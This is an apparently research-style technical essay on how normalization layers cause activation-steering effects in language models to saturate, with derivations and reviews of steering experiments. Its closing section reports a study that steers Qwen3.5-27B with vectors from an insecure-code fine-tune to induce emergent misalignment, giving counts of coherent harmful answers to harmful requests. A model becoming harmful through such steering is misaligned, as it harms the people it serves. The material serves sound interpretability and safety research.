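In Gemma 2 and 3, the next sublayer takes $\mathrm{Norm}(h+\alpha v)$ as input, as in pre-norm. A second normalization then fixes the length of the sublayer's output before it is added to the residual stream. The stream still contains $\alpha v$, the later outputs are bounded, and a final normalization comes before the unembedding. The pre-norm proof therefore applies here too, and the limiting logits are again $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$.

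The bound is easier to compute than in pre-norm, where it depends on the weights of every attention and MLP sublayer. With an output RMSNorm, it depends only on the gains:

$$|R(\alpha)|\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\sum_k \max_i |g_{k,i}|$$

where the sum runs over the sublayers after the steered layer and $g_k$ is the gain of the $k$-th output normalization. For Gemma 2, one must add 1 to each stored value, because the model multiplies by $1+\gamma$ and stores only $\gamma$, as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows in its equations for the attention block.

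With 4,096 coordinates and gains of 1, each sublayer adds a vector of length 64. The sum of forty such vectors has length 2,560 at most, when they all point the same way, and about 405 when they are perpendicular to each other. A steering vector of length 4,050 would be about 6 degrees from the final direction in the perpendicular case (with $h$ left out), and up to 39 degrees in the worst case. Trained gains can be well above 1, which would raise both totals in proportion.

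Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest that the total is usually far below the worst case. They tracked the variance of the stream in models they trained, which had 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters. With input and output normalization, the variance grew roughly in proportion to depth, as it would if the outputs were nearly perpendicular. In pre-norm models, it grew exponentially, so the last layers wrote much longer vectors than the early ones. A vector added in the middle of a pre-norm model therefore probably has to be longer, relative to the stream at that layer, than in a model with input and output normalization before the logits settle.

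Kan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion theoretically, by deriving a bound on the stream's average coordinate size that grows only linearly with depth. They also prove that training a pre-norm model without weight decay can lead to unbounded outputs. This doesn't contradict the bound used in the steering proof, because their theorem is about the weights that training might produce, whereas steering acts on a trained model with fixed weights.

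#### OLMo 2 and unnormalized inputs

OLMo 2 also has bounded sublayer outputs and a final normalization, so its limiting logits are $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ too. But its sublayers read the stream itself:

$$h'=h+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(h))$$

$$h_{\text{next}}=h'+\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{MLP}(h'))$$

(In the second equation of *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the MLP's input is the stream from before the attention step, which is presumably a misprint.) The MLP's input grows with $\alpha$, and its SwiGLU output grows as $\alpha^2$. The output normalization removes this growth, so the MLP's contribution approaches a vector of ordinary size that depends only on $v$. This vector generally differs from what a pre-norm MLP with the same weights would add, because the huge input pushes every gate fully open or closed.

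The output normalization can have a large effect even without steering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* calculated how much each attention head in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contributes. The total was 3.05 times too large when the calculation left out the normalization, and 0.9999 times the correct value when it was included. The same calculation for Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, needed no correction.

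Attention computes a query and a key for each token, then scores pairs of tokens by how well one's query matches the other's key. OLMo 2 uses QK-norm, which applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys before the scores are computed, to stop the scores from growing so large that training diverges. QK-norm also keeps the scores bounded under steering. If the experimenter steers every token, all the keys become nearly identical, and the head spreads its attention according to position alone. Without QK-norm, the scores would grow with $\alpha$, and attention would become all-or-nothing, as in post-norm.

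QK-norm doesn't apply to the value vectors, which matters most when the experimenter steers only one token. That token's value vector grows with $\alpha$ while the others stay the same size, so it eventually dominates the weighted average even if it gets very little attention. Suppose a later token gives the steered one 1% of its attention, and the steered value vector is 1,000 times as long as a typical one. The steered token then contributes a vector 10 times the typical length to the average, while all the other tokens together contribute at most about one typical length. After the output normalization, the other tokens' contribution has no more than about a tenth of its usual strength. In a pre-norm model with the same attention weights, it would keep almost all of its strength.

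The steered stream stays enormous, so the same thing happens in every later attention sublayer. Later tokens keep their own content, and attention adds only a vector of ordinary size to their streams, but that vector now carries little information from the rest of the prompt. By this derivation, a huge coefficient at one early position should do far more damage in OLMo 2 than in Llama 3 or Gemma 2, unless the value matrices suppress $v$.

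### Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh, the function from the earlier attention-sink experiment, as a replacement for every normalization layer, including the last:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)=g\odot\tanh(\kappa h)+b$$

The tanh function is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The learned parameter $\kappa$ sets how soon it levels off. Zhu and colleagues proposed Dynamic Tanh because LayerNorm's outputs in trained networks often form a similar S-shaped curve when plotted against its inputs. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the training loss with Dynamic Tanh was within 0.01 of the loss with RMSNorm at every size.

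Dynamic Tanh squashes large values but isn't scale-invariant, so the limit changes. If no coordinate of $v$ is zero,

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h+\alpha v)\;\longrightarrow\;g\odot\mathrm{sign}(v)+b$$

where $\mathrm{sign}(v)$ has a 1 for every positive coordinate of $v$ and a −1 for every negative one. The limit contains the sign pattern of $v$ and discards the relative sizes of its coordinates. Sublayers read bounded inputs, so their outputs are bounded, and $\alpha v$ stays in the stream. The logits therefore approach $W(g\odot\mathrm{sign}(v)+b)$, with the gain and bias of the last layer. Later sublayers can still flip a sign, but only in coordinates where their combined output is larger than $\alpha v$.

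For $v=(3,3,-9,-1)$, the limit is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which is 37 degrees away from $v$. In high dimensions, a steering vector whose coordinates follow a bell curve around zero is also about 37 degrees away from its limit. The vector $(9,1,-1,-3)$ has the same limit as $v$, though it is 64 degrees away from $v$.

Losing relative size can change which words the model favours. In the earlier three-word vocabulary, strong steering under RMSNorm gave "joyful" a probability of 0.72. With the same unembedding and Dynamic Tanh, the limiting logits of "sweet", "joyful" and "happy" are all 2, so each word gets a probability of one third. A model trained with Dynamic Tanh would have a different unembedding, but the example shows that a steering direction that works well at moderate strength can stop favouring any word over the others in the limit.

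As steering strength grows, RMSNorm shrinks every coordinate of the original activation $h$ by the same factor, while Dynamic Tanh erases $h$ quickly where $v$ is large and leaves it nearly intact where $v$ is close to zero. If $v$ is exactly zero in some coordinates, steering at any strength leaves the next sublayer's input in those coordinates unchanged, so the output can still depend on the prompt.

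Real steering vectors rarely contain exact zeros, but their many small coordinates slow convergence. Suppose the coordinates of $h$ and $v$ are both normally distributed with a typical size of 1, and $\kappa=0.5$. At $\alpha=100$, the output is about 10% of its length away from the limit, compared with 1% under RMSNorm. At $\alpha=10{,}000$, the figures are 1% and 0.01%. Over this range, the distance falls roughly as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, compared with $1/\alpha$ under RMSNorm.

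Other functions that squash each coordinate separately have the same sign-pattern limit. One is Derf, which uses the error function instead of tanh. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) studies it alongside Dynamic Tanh. Another is DyISRU, which handles outliers more like normalization does. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and proposes DyISRU as an alternative.

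## Does normalization cause the plateaus seen in experiments?

Normalization almost certainly causes the plateau in cross-entropy. The experiments don't show whether it also causes the plateaus in behavioural scores, because any score with a maximum would flatten even in a model without normalization. The main evidence comes from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, who steered eleven language models at very high strengths. Repeating their sweep on a model without normalization would be a more direct test. Versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm's rescaling exist, but nobody appears to have published a steering sweep on them.

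### The eleven-model experiments

The eleven models range in size from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, which the researchers trained themselves, to Qwen 3 8B. The others are GPT-2 with 0.12, 0.77 and 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 0.6 and 4 billion, Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing each of twelve concepts. The comparison set for each concept was either 500 texts expressing the opposite or 500 texts that the model under test generated from an empty prompt. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each text, took the difference between the two sets' means, and used it to steer every prompt position, usually in a middle layer.

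They took the eight most likely next tokens at $\alpha=200$ and traced their probabilities back to $\alpha=0$. As $\alpha$ increased, most of these probabilities rose to a peak and then declined, and a few kept rising. The pattern was the same for vectors rescaled to length 1 with strengths up to 2,000, for sets of 10 texts instead of 500, and for steering at the last prompt token only. The table gives some of the ten most likely tokens at $\alpha=200$, pooled across models.

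| Concept | Likely next tokens at $\alpha=200$ |
|---|---|
| apathetic | okay, whatnot, probably |
| depression | sadness, despair, discomfort |
| evil | horrifying, terror, murderous |
| humorous | comedic, silly, hilarious |
| impolite | rude, insulting, disrespectful |
| joy | happiness, ecstatic, laughter |
| lying | absurd, thieves, truth |
| optimistic | cheerful, optimism, someday |
| math | algebra, geometric, Pythagorean |
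| coding | software, digital, robot |
| medical | neurological, patients, diagnostic |
| sycophancy | brilliant, admiring, impeccable |

Steering early layers produced top tokens that were less related to the concept. At $\alpha=-200$, none of the selected tokens related to it.

The concept probability, the share of completions in which the judge found the concept, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the predicted shape as "more often true than false" across their additional runs. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, less consistent for Llama 2 than for other models, and erratic for early layers. Some dipped in the middle before rising again.

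Cross-entropy followed a more regular pattern. On a million tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text, it formed a U around $\alpha=0$ and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. The same shape appeared for early, middle and late layers.

They also tested the evil vector on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, and the score fell as steering grew stronger. But an MMLU curve has the same weakness as a concept score. The score can't fall much below 25% even when the model has lost all ability, so the curve would flatten there with or without normalization.

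### Why an S-shaped concept score proves little

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model that has no normalization and stores one freely chosen vector for each prompt. They assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a prompt contains tokens of only one concept, and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

In this model, steering changes each token's probability according to its log-odds $M(z)$, and Theorem 3.3 explains why the token curves peak. A token's probability rises as long as its log-odds exceed the current average over the whole distribution. Steering keeps raising that average, so it eventually exceeds the log-odds of every token except those with the highest. Tokens outside the concept have lower log-odds, so they peak before the concept's tokens.

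Theorem 3.6 applies the same reasoning to a whole concept. Let $F$ be the total probability of its tokens. Then

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha}=F\,(1-F)\,\big(M_{\text{in}}-M_{\text{out}}\big)$$

where $M_{\text{in}}$ is the average log-odds of tokens in the concept and $M_{\text{out}}$ is the average of all the others, both weighted by current probability. For the target concept the difference is always positive, so $F$ keeps rising. The factor $F$ keeps the rise slow at the start, and $1-F$ slows it again near the top.

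Suppose the difference stays at 0.5 and the concept starts with a probability of 1%. The probability reaches 50% at $\alpha\approx9$ and 99% at $\alpha\approx18$. Increasing $\alpha$ by another 9 adds less than one percentage point, so the probability curve flattens even though the logits keep growing.

The judge adds a separate ceiling because it is instructed to pass any completion containing a word linked to the concept, even if the text makes no sense. If each word of a 50-word completion independently had a 5% chance of being such a word, 92% of completions would pass. Doubling that chance to 10% would raise the pass rate only to 99.5%, so the score would be nearly flat.

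A score computed from sampled completions can also plateau at its low end. With 384 completions at each steering strength, a concept whose tokens are rare may never appear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the underlying probabilities can then change a good deal while the measured score stays almost constant.

#### Dips that came from the judge

When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil at layer 12, the concept score rose, fell and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had scored as evil. Most of this early spike disappeared after they added examples of gloomy but harmless text to the judge's prompt and told it to answer yes only when malicious harm or cruelty was the dominant meaning. A similar change gave the joy curve a cleaner S-shape.

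Other departures from the S-shape occurred because, at some strengths, the most likely token was a dash or a full stop. The completions then degenerated into punctuation, and the concept score dropped.

The choice of judge mattered less than the prompt, as long as the judge could follow instructions. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced similar curves, while Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without instruction training, produced unreliable ones. The ceiling remains even when the judges agree, because they all answered the same permissive question.

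### Cross-entropy separates the explanations

Unlike a concept score, cross-entropy has no ceiling. Consider any model whose logits are linear in $\alpha$, with $\ell_z$ the unsteered logit of token $z$ and $u_z$ the amount that each unit of strength adds to it. If the correct next token is $z$, the loss is

$$-\ell_z-\alpha u_z+\log\sum_{z'}e^{\ell_{z'}+\alpha u_{z'}}$$

At large $\alpha$, the tokens with the largest $u$ dominate the sum, and the last term grows as $\alpha u_{\max}$. Averaged over a text, the loss therefore approaches a straight line with slope

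$$u_{\max}-\bar u$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of $u_z$ over the tokens that actually occur. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, $u_z$ equals $M(z)$ plus a constant that cancels. They state a theorem only for small $\alpha$, but two steps in their proofs together give the same slope. For the earlier three-word example, the slope is $3.6-1.8=1.8$, which is the rate found there.

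If the logits keep growing linearly with steering strength $\alpha$, the logarithm of the sum is a convex function of $\alpha$ and the other two terms are linear. The whole loss is then convex, so its slope can never decrease and the loss can't rise and then level off. The measured plateaus therefore rule out this linear growth, regardless of the training data or how good the model is.

With a final normalization layer, the loss approaches the finite value derived earlier. An example with a two-token vocabulary shows how differently the two measurements change. Suppose both tokens have equal logits before steering and are equally common in the text. Without normalization, each unit of $\alpha$ widens the gap between their logits by 1. With RMSNorm, if the vector is perpendicular to the activation and $\rho=\alpha/4$, the gap is $\alpha/\sqrt{1+(\alpha/4)^2}$, which never exceeds 4.

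| $\alpha$ | Favoured token's probability, no normalization | Same, RMSNorm | Rise in cross-entropy, no normalization | Same, RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 4.31 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 49.31 | 1.32 |

No judge could reliably tell a probability of 0.98 from one of 1.00, but at $\alpha=100$ cross-entropy rises 37 times as much without normalization as with it.

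The bottom of the U is no help in choosing between the explanations. Theorem 3.8 gives the rise in cross-entropy near zero as

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha)\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}(M)}$$

where the variance is that of the log-odds under the model's predictions for one prompt, averaged over prompts. In the two-token example the log-odds are 0.5 and −0.5, so the variance is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.125 at $\alpha=1$, close to the exact 0.12. But a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any smooth change to its predictions raises the loss quadratically at first. A normalized model would do the same.

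#### How far the measured curves go

The plateau in cross-entropy means that the output distribution has stopped changing in any way that affects the loss. Since the residual stream keeps growing with $\alpha$, normalization is the only known part of these models that could produce the plateau. This argument is strong, but it is based on the architecture rather than on an experiment that removed the normalization.

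Cross-entropy also matches the assumptions of Proposition 4.1 better than the concept score does. In the cross-entropy runs, the text is the input, so the vector is added at every position, whereas in the generation runs it is added only at the prompt positions.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compare the shape of the curves with the theory. The height of the plateau would be a stricter test, because one can compute it in advance from $v$, the final normalization layer, the unembedding and the token frequencies in the text. A simpler test would be to shuffle the text. Once the output no longer depends on the prompt, the shuffled text should get the same score as the original.

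Raw logits would be more informative than either. If an experimenter plots the logit gap between two tokens against $\alpha$, the line stays straight when softmax saturation causes the plateau and levels off when normalization does. With linear logits, a token's probability approaches 1 exponentially in $\alpha$, whereas with normalization the remaining distance to the limit shrinks only as a power of $\alpha$, typically $1/\alpha$.

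Another result fits the normalization account but does not prove it. In the simplified model, probability collapses onto the tokens with the highest log-odds. In the real models, the dominant tokens had extreme log-odds when the experimenters steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered an intermediate one. The final-layer match is expected because $v$ is then a difference between average final activations, which the unembedding turns into roughly a difference between average logits. An intermediate-layer vector has no such link to the log-odds, so $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$ can favour other tokens. But a deep network without normalization could also depart from the simplified model, because its later layers would transform the vector.

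### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

The natural way to test the cause is to take away the rescaling and see whether the plateau goes with it. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, produced the first suitable model from GPT-2 Small. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes. They replaced each LayerNorm with

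$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(h)=\frac{h-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot g+b$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a fixed number close to the average standard deviation of the activations at that point. The mean subtraction, the gain and the bias all remain, but they are linear operations. The only thing missing is the division by each activation's own size, which is exactly the part that causes the geometric limit.

A fixed divisor is a reasonable substitute because the standard deviation varies little from one token to another, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers. Even so, replacing every layer at once broke the model beyond repair, with the loss staying far above 20. Heimersheim instead replaced one layer at a time and let the model recover in between:

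1. He started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, working up from the first block.
2. He then split the LayerNorm before each attention sublayer in two, one copy for the queries and keys and one for the values. The value copy was more sensitive, so he replaced it later.
3. The LayerNorm before the unembedding came next.
4. The first token and the end-of-text markers had their own, larger divisor until the end of the procedure, when he removed these exceptions one by one.

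The whole run used about 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one GPU. For the larger models, Baroni and colleagues recomputed the average divisor during training and penalized activations whose standard deviation differed from the typical one.

The models lose little accuracy without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 models for the same number of steps, to separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of extra training. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the models without LayerNorm had a cross-entropy about 0.06 higher than these controls for Small and Medium, 0.01 higher for Large and 0.02 higher for XL. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. They concluded in their abstract that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm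 at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim that it is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

#### Signs of what steering would do

Without LayerNorm, the XL model had some extremely high losses, which look much like the unbounded loss that removing normalization should allow. Its average cross-entropy on the unfiltered Pile was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original GPT-2 XL, although the medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01. About 99.9% of the losses were below 49, so the remaining 0.1% must average more than 80,000. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a loss of only 10.8. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences, which contain tokens absent from the fine-tuning data, such as control characters. They don't trace the cause further, but a final LayerNorm would have bounded the logits and therefore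 the loss.

Confidence neurons in GPT-2 allow a more controlled comparison. They write vectors that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, but they change the length of the residual stream, which makes the final LayerNorm scale all the logits up or down together. Baroni and colleagues found that these neurons have no effect in the models without LayerNorm. An added vector's entire effect on the output can therefore come from changing the final LayerNorm's divisor, and fixing that divisor removes the effect.

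They also measured how well a linear estimate that holds the final divisor constant captures each attention head's direct effect on the logits of GPT-2 Small. Its average error was 49% of the effect in the original model and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. Adding $\alpha v$ after the last block of a model without LayerNorm therefore makes the logits exactly linear in $\alpha$. By the convexity argument, the cross-entropy then can't level off after rising.

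The outcome is less certain for a vector added in a middle layer. GPT-2's MLPs use GELU, which behaves like ReLU for large inputs, so without normalization their outputs grow in proportion to $\alpha$, as do the value vectors in attention. The final stream, the logits and eventually the cross-entropy should therefore all keep growing about linearly. The growth could be steep, because each sublayer also acts on what the earlier ones added. If 40 sublayers each lengthened the steered component by 5%, it would be about seven times as long by the end. The sublayers could also cancel part of the vector.

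A sweep on these models would need little new work because Baroni and colleagues have released them along with their fine-tuned controls, and three of the four sizes (Small, Large and XL) match GPT-2 models that Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered. If normalization causes the plateau, cross-entropy should level off in the controls and keep rising in the models without LayerNorm. The concept score should level off in both.

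#### The closest existing experiments

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) compared GPT-2 Large with its LayerNorm-free version in *Activation Plateaus*, but they studied a different kind of plateau. They took two prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and gradually moved that word's early-layer activation from its value in the first prompt to its value in the second. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output for much of the way, switched abruptly, and then stayed close to the second's.

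The curves were almost identical without LayerNorm. Holding the MLP outputs constant eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus therefore come mainly from the MLPs, or at least the MLPs can produce them without LayerNorm. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that a model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm may have learned to perform its function in other components.

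This plateau surrounds ordinary activations and makes the model insensitive to small changes, whereas saturation appears after a very large change. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies the same insensitivity by rotating activations while keeping their length constant, so a growing divisor can't cause it. In an S-shaped steering curve, the MLPs could therefore cause the flat start, and the softmax, the judge or normalization could cause the flat top.

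*Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested how normalization affects steering in an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those for neighbouring layers, so the paper trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Performance largely recovered once the insertion point came after the input normalization of layer 25, so that normalization was limiting the vector's effect. This is evidence that a normalization layer can weaken steering, but not that it causes a plateau. The experiment didn't vary steering strength, and the limit may have come from the gain, which can shrink the coordinates that a vector relies on.

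The cause can also be tested in an ordinary model without retraining. An experimenter can run a text unsteered, record the final normalization's divisor at every token, and reuse those divisors while steering. At $\alpha=0$ this leaves the model's output unchanged. *Conditional Co-Ablation* froze divisors in this way to study ablations in GPT-2 small. With only the final divisor frozen, the later sublayers still receive normalized inputs and their total output stays bounded, so the logits must grow linearly at high strength. The behavior as $\alpha$ goes to infinity is therefore already known, but the experiment would show how much of the flattening at a particular strength, such as 50 or 200, comes from the final divisor and how much from the sublayers' response.

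## At what strength does the plateau begin, and does useful steering reach it?

When an experimenter steers every token, useful strengths are probably well below the plateau. In a 2026 comparison on three models, the best strengths were mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 times the length of the activation. The next sublayer's input starts to level off at about 3 times that length. The model's output often levels off later, and the text is usually incoherent by then.

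### Why the raw multiplier means little

The size of $\alpha$ depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, steered models with the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. For Qwen3.5-27B, they used a strength of 9 when the fine-tuning had lasted one epoch (one pass through the training data) and a strength of 3 when it had lasted three, at the same layers. A model with less fine-tuning presumably differs less from the original, so its difference vector is shorter and needs a larger multiplier. (Other training settings changed as well, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

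Where the plateau begins also depends on the length of the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* points out that this length varies between model families and with depth. The plateaus that Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured at $\alpha=200$ therefore don't show where a plateau would begin in a different model, or even at a different layer of the same one.

Relative strength removes both problems. If the activation is perpendicular to $v$, steering turns it by an angle $\theta=\arctan\rho$ before the gain. The effect of a given percentage increase in strength is then

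$$\frac{d\theta}{d\ln\rho}=\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}$$

which is largest at $\rho=1$ and falls off equally on either side. Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 turns the activation by 18 degrees, and so does doubling it from 1 to 2. Going from 3 to 6 adds 9 degrees, and going from 10 to 20 adds only 3. On a logarithmic axis, the angle therefore follows an S-curve centred on the point where the added vector is as long as the activation.

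Any starting point for the plateau is a convention. A reasonable choice is $\rho=3$, where the activation is within about 18 degrees of $v$.

### The next sublayer levels off before the output

Because later sublayers add to the stream, the next sublayer's input can saturate well before the logits do. Two relative strengths make the gap measurable:

$$\rho_{\text{in}}=\frac{\alpha|v|}{|h|},\qquad \rho_{\text{out}}=\frac{\alpha|v|}{|h+R(\alpha)|}$$

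The first compares the added vector with the stream at the steered layer and determines what the next sublayer reads. The second compares the added vector with everything else in the stream at the final normalization, including the total $R(\alpha)$ that later sublayers write. The output levels off only when $\rho_{\text{out}}$ is large.

Saturating the model's output takes a stronger vector than saturating the next sublayer's input, and the gap depends on how much the residual stream grows. In a 2023 measurement on GPT-2 XL, the stream's length grew by about 4.5% per layer, or a factor of $1.045^{24}\approx2.9$ over 24 layers. Suppose a vector is added halfway through this 48-layer model, and later sublayers write about as much as they would without steering. The vector's length relative to the rest of the stream then falls from $\rho_{\text{in}}$ where it is added to $\rho_{\text{out}}\approx\rho_{\text{in}}/2.9$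 at the output. A vector with $\rho_{\text{in}}=3$ nearly saturates the next sublayer's input, but by the output it is only about as long as the rest of the stream. It would need $\rho_{\text{in}}\approx8.7$ to be as close to saturation there.

The gap is wider for early layers. The same growth rate gives a factor of 5.8 over 40 layers and 1.6 over 10. These figures are approximate because the steady growth covered only layers 5 to 41, so the last few layers are an extrapolation. The first token also doesn't follow the trend, as expected from its massive activation.

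Among newer models, the exponential growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and in Kim and colleagues' pre-norm models should produce a similar gap. The gap should be smaller in models with input and output normalization, such as Gemma 2 and 3. If the variance grows in proportion to depth, the stream's length grows only as the square root of depth, which is a factor of about 1.4 from the middle of the network to the end.

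The table gives the angle by which adding a vector $v$ halfway through each kind of model turns the activation, assuming that everything else in the stream is perpendicular to $v$.

| $\rho_{\text{in}}$ | At the next sublayer | At the output, stream grows 2.9 times | At the output, stream grows 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 10° | 19° |
| 1 | 45° | 19° | 35° |
| 3 | 72° | 46° | 65° |
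| 8.7 | 83° | 72° | 81° |
| 30 | 88° | 84° | 87° |

The estimate depends on later sublayers writing about as much as usual. There is some reason to expect this. Normalization removes the stream's length from each sublayer's input, and much of the growth in that length in GPT-2 XL seems to come from later layers having larger effective weights, so those layers would still write long vectors whatever the experimenter added earlier.

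Still, the direction of a sublayer's input also affects the size of its output. In the 2023 tests, random vectors of normal size made GPT-2 XL's MLPs produce outputs with much larger norms than real activations did, because about four times as many neurons were active. Strong steering may also give sublayers unusual inputs. If they produce larger outputs as a result, the plateau will begin at a higher strength than the table suggests, but if their outputs point partly along $v$, it will begin at a lower one.

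An experimenter can avoid most of this guesswork by running the steered model and recording the residual stream just before the final normalization. Subtracting $\alpha v$ from it leaves $h+R(\alpha)$, whose length gives $\rho_{\text{out}}$.

### A small vector that normalization can block

Normalization can weaken steering for reasons other than the size of the vector. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a single vector at a single layer in each run, with the rest of the model frozen. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where steering was weak at layers 23 and 24.

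Without steering, the model averaged 14.3% on six maths benchmarks when sampling its answers. With one trained vector, it averaged 35.1% to 40.1% for every layer before the last, except those two.

| Layer of the vector | Average score, sampled answers | Average score, most likely token each time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 35.5% | 37.1% |
| 23 | 20.9% | 31.4% |
| 24 | 21.1% | 33.4% |
| 25 | 38.2% | 40.8% |

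The drop at layers 23 and 24 is far too large to be noise. It mostly disappeared when the vector was added after layer 25's input normalization.

Several details of this result don't fit saturation. Every layer in a pre-norm model normalizes its input, so a limit caused only by the vector's size should not single out one layer. Vectors added at layer 22 or earlier work well even though they are still in the residual stream at layer 25, although the layers in between can first convert them into something more useful. Llama 3.1 8B has the same kind of normalization but shows no comparable drop, with scores between 21.1% and 22.5% for layers 22 to 25.

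Training could also change the length of these vectors, so it could have corrected one that was too long or too short. Training doesn't always find the best length, but the problem seems more likely to be the vectors' direction.

The vectors' directions support this. For each layer, the researchers measured how closely the shift from its vector matched the vector trained for the next layer. The cosine was 0.17 from layer 24 to layer 25, the lowest for any pair of neighbouring layers, and 0.68 from layer 23 to layer 24, the highest. Training therefore found similar solutions for the two weak layers and a quite different one for layer 25. This difference would fit a limit that comes from the gain at layer 25.

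When the model always picks its most likely token, the gap between layers 24 and 25 shrinks from 17.1 percentage points to 7.4 (last column). The weak layer-24 vector probably often puts the right token first but doesn't make it likely enough for sampling to choose it reliably.

Moving the vector past the normalization bypasses the division and the gain, but it also means that the vector enters only the attention sublayer of layer 25 and no longer stays in the residual stream. The recovery shows that the old position was bad, but not which of these changes mattered. Multiplying the layer-24 vector by 0.5, 2 and 4 would be a simple check. If saturation were the cause, the larger multipliers should barely change the score. Saturation would also be surprising in a vector that training had kept small.

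### The strengths that work best

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sweeps the relative strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, adding the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and at layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B.

The tested method takes the difference between a concept's average activation and the average over all concepts, then removes directions, such as topic or writing style, that vary at least as much in the other concepts. For each of 50 concepts in AxBench, a steering benchmark, the researchers chose the strength with the best overall score. The score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from a judge model: how well the response expressed the concept, how closely it related to the instruction and how fluent it was. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so a response that expresses the concept in broken text gets no credit.

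Counting the chosen strengths gives the following.

| Model | Median | Concepts with a strength of 0.5 to 0.9 | Concepts with a strength of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6 | 44 of 50 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 37 of 50 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 44 of 50 | 4 |

In 140 of 150 cases, the best strength was below the top of the range, and stronger steering gave a worse result. The median strengths would turn an activation perpendicular to $v$ by 31 to 35 degrees at the steered layer, less than halfway to $v$. If the stream then grew by a factor of 2.9, as in the second half of GPT-2 XL, a strength of 0.6 would turn the final activation by about 12 degrees.

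The results are less clear for ordinary difference-of-means vectors, whose best strengths were scattered from 0.1 to 1.0. Of the 150 vectors, 20 did best at 1.0, the highest strength tested, so some of these might have done better above it. Many others had a best strength of 0.1, possibly only because they failed at every strength, which would make the choice nearly arbitrary.

Accepting lower-quality text would not change the answer much, at least within the range tested. On a test of personality traits, the researchers counted only strengths at which fluency and relevance to the task both scored at least 85 out of 100. Difference-of-means steering then raised the trait score over the unsteered model by an average of 18% across the three models. Lowering both requirements to 50 increased the gain to 24%.

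These results show where useful steering peaks, but they don't trace the curve from there to the plateau, since the sweep ends at $\rho=1$.

### When the text breaks down

If the experimenter steers every token, including the generated ones, the text must lose coherence before the output fully levels off, because at that limit the model draws each word independently of the others. How much earlier this happens is an open question.

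Cao and colleagues report the most dramatic figures, from a study of emergent misalignment. This occurs when training on a narrow harmful task makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. They took vectors from a Qwen3.5-27B model fine-tuned to write insecure code and added them to the original model at layers 0 to 15 simultaneously. They then gave the steered model 313 harmful requests, and a judge model scored each response for coherence from 0 to 100.

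- At strength 1, all 313 responses scored above 50, the threshold for coherence. Only one was both coherent and harmful.
- At strength 2.5, 117 responses were both coherent and harmful, the most at any strength they tried.
- At strength 3, only 63 responses passed the coherence check, and 40 of them were harmful.
- At strength 5, four responses passed and none was harmful.

At strength 5, some responses were nearly empty or consisted of formatting markers. As Cao and colleagues point out, the fall in harmful responses above strength 2.5 therefore does not show that the model had become safe again.

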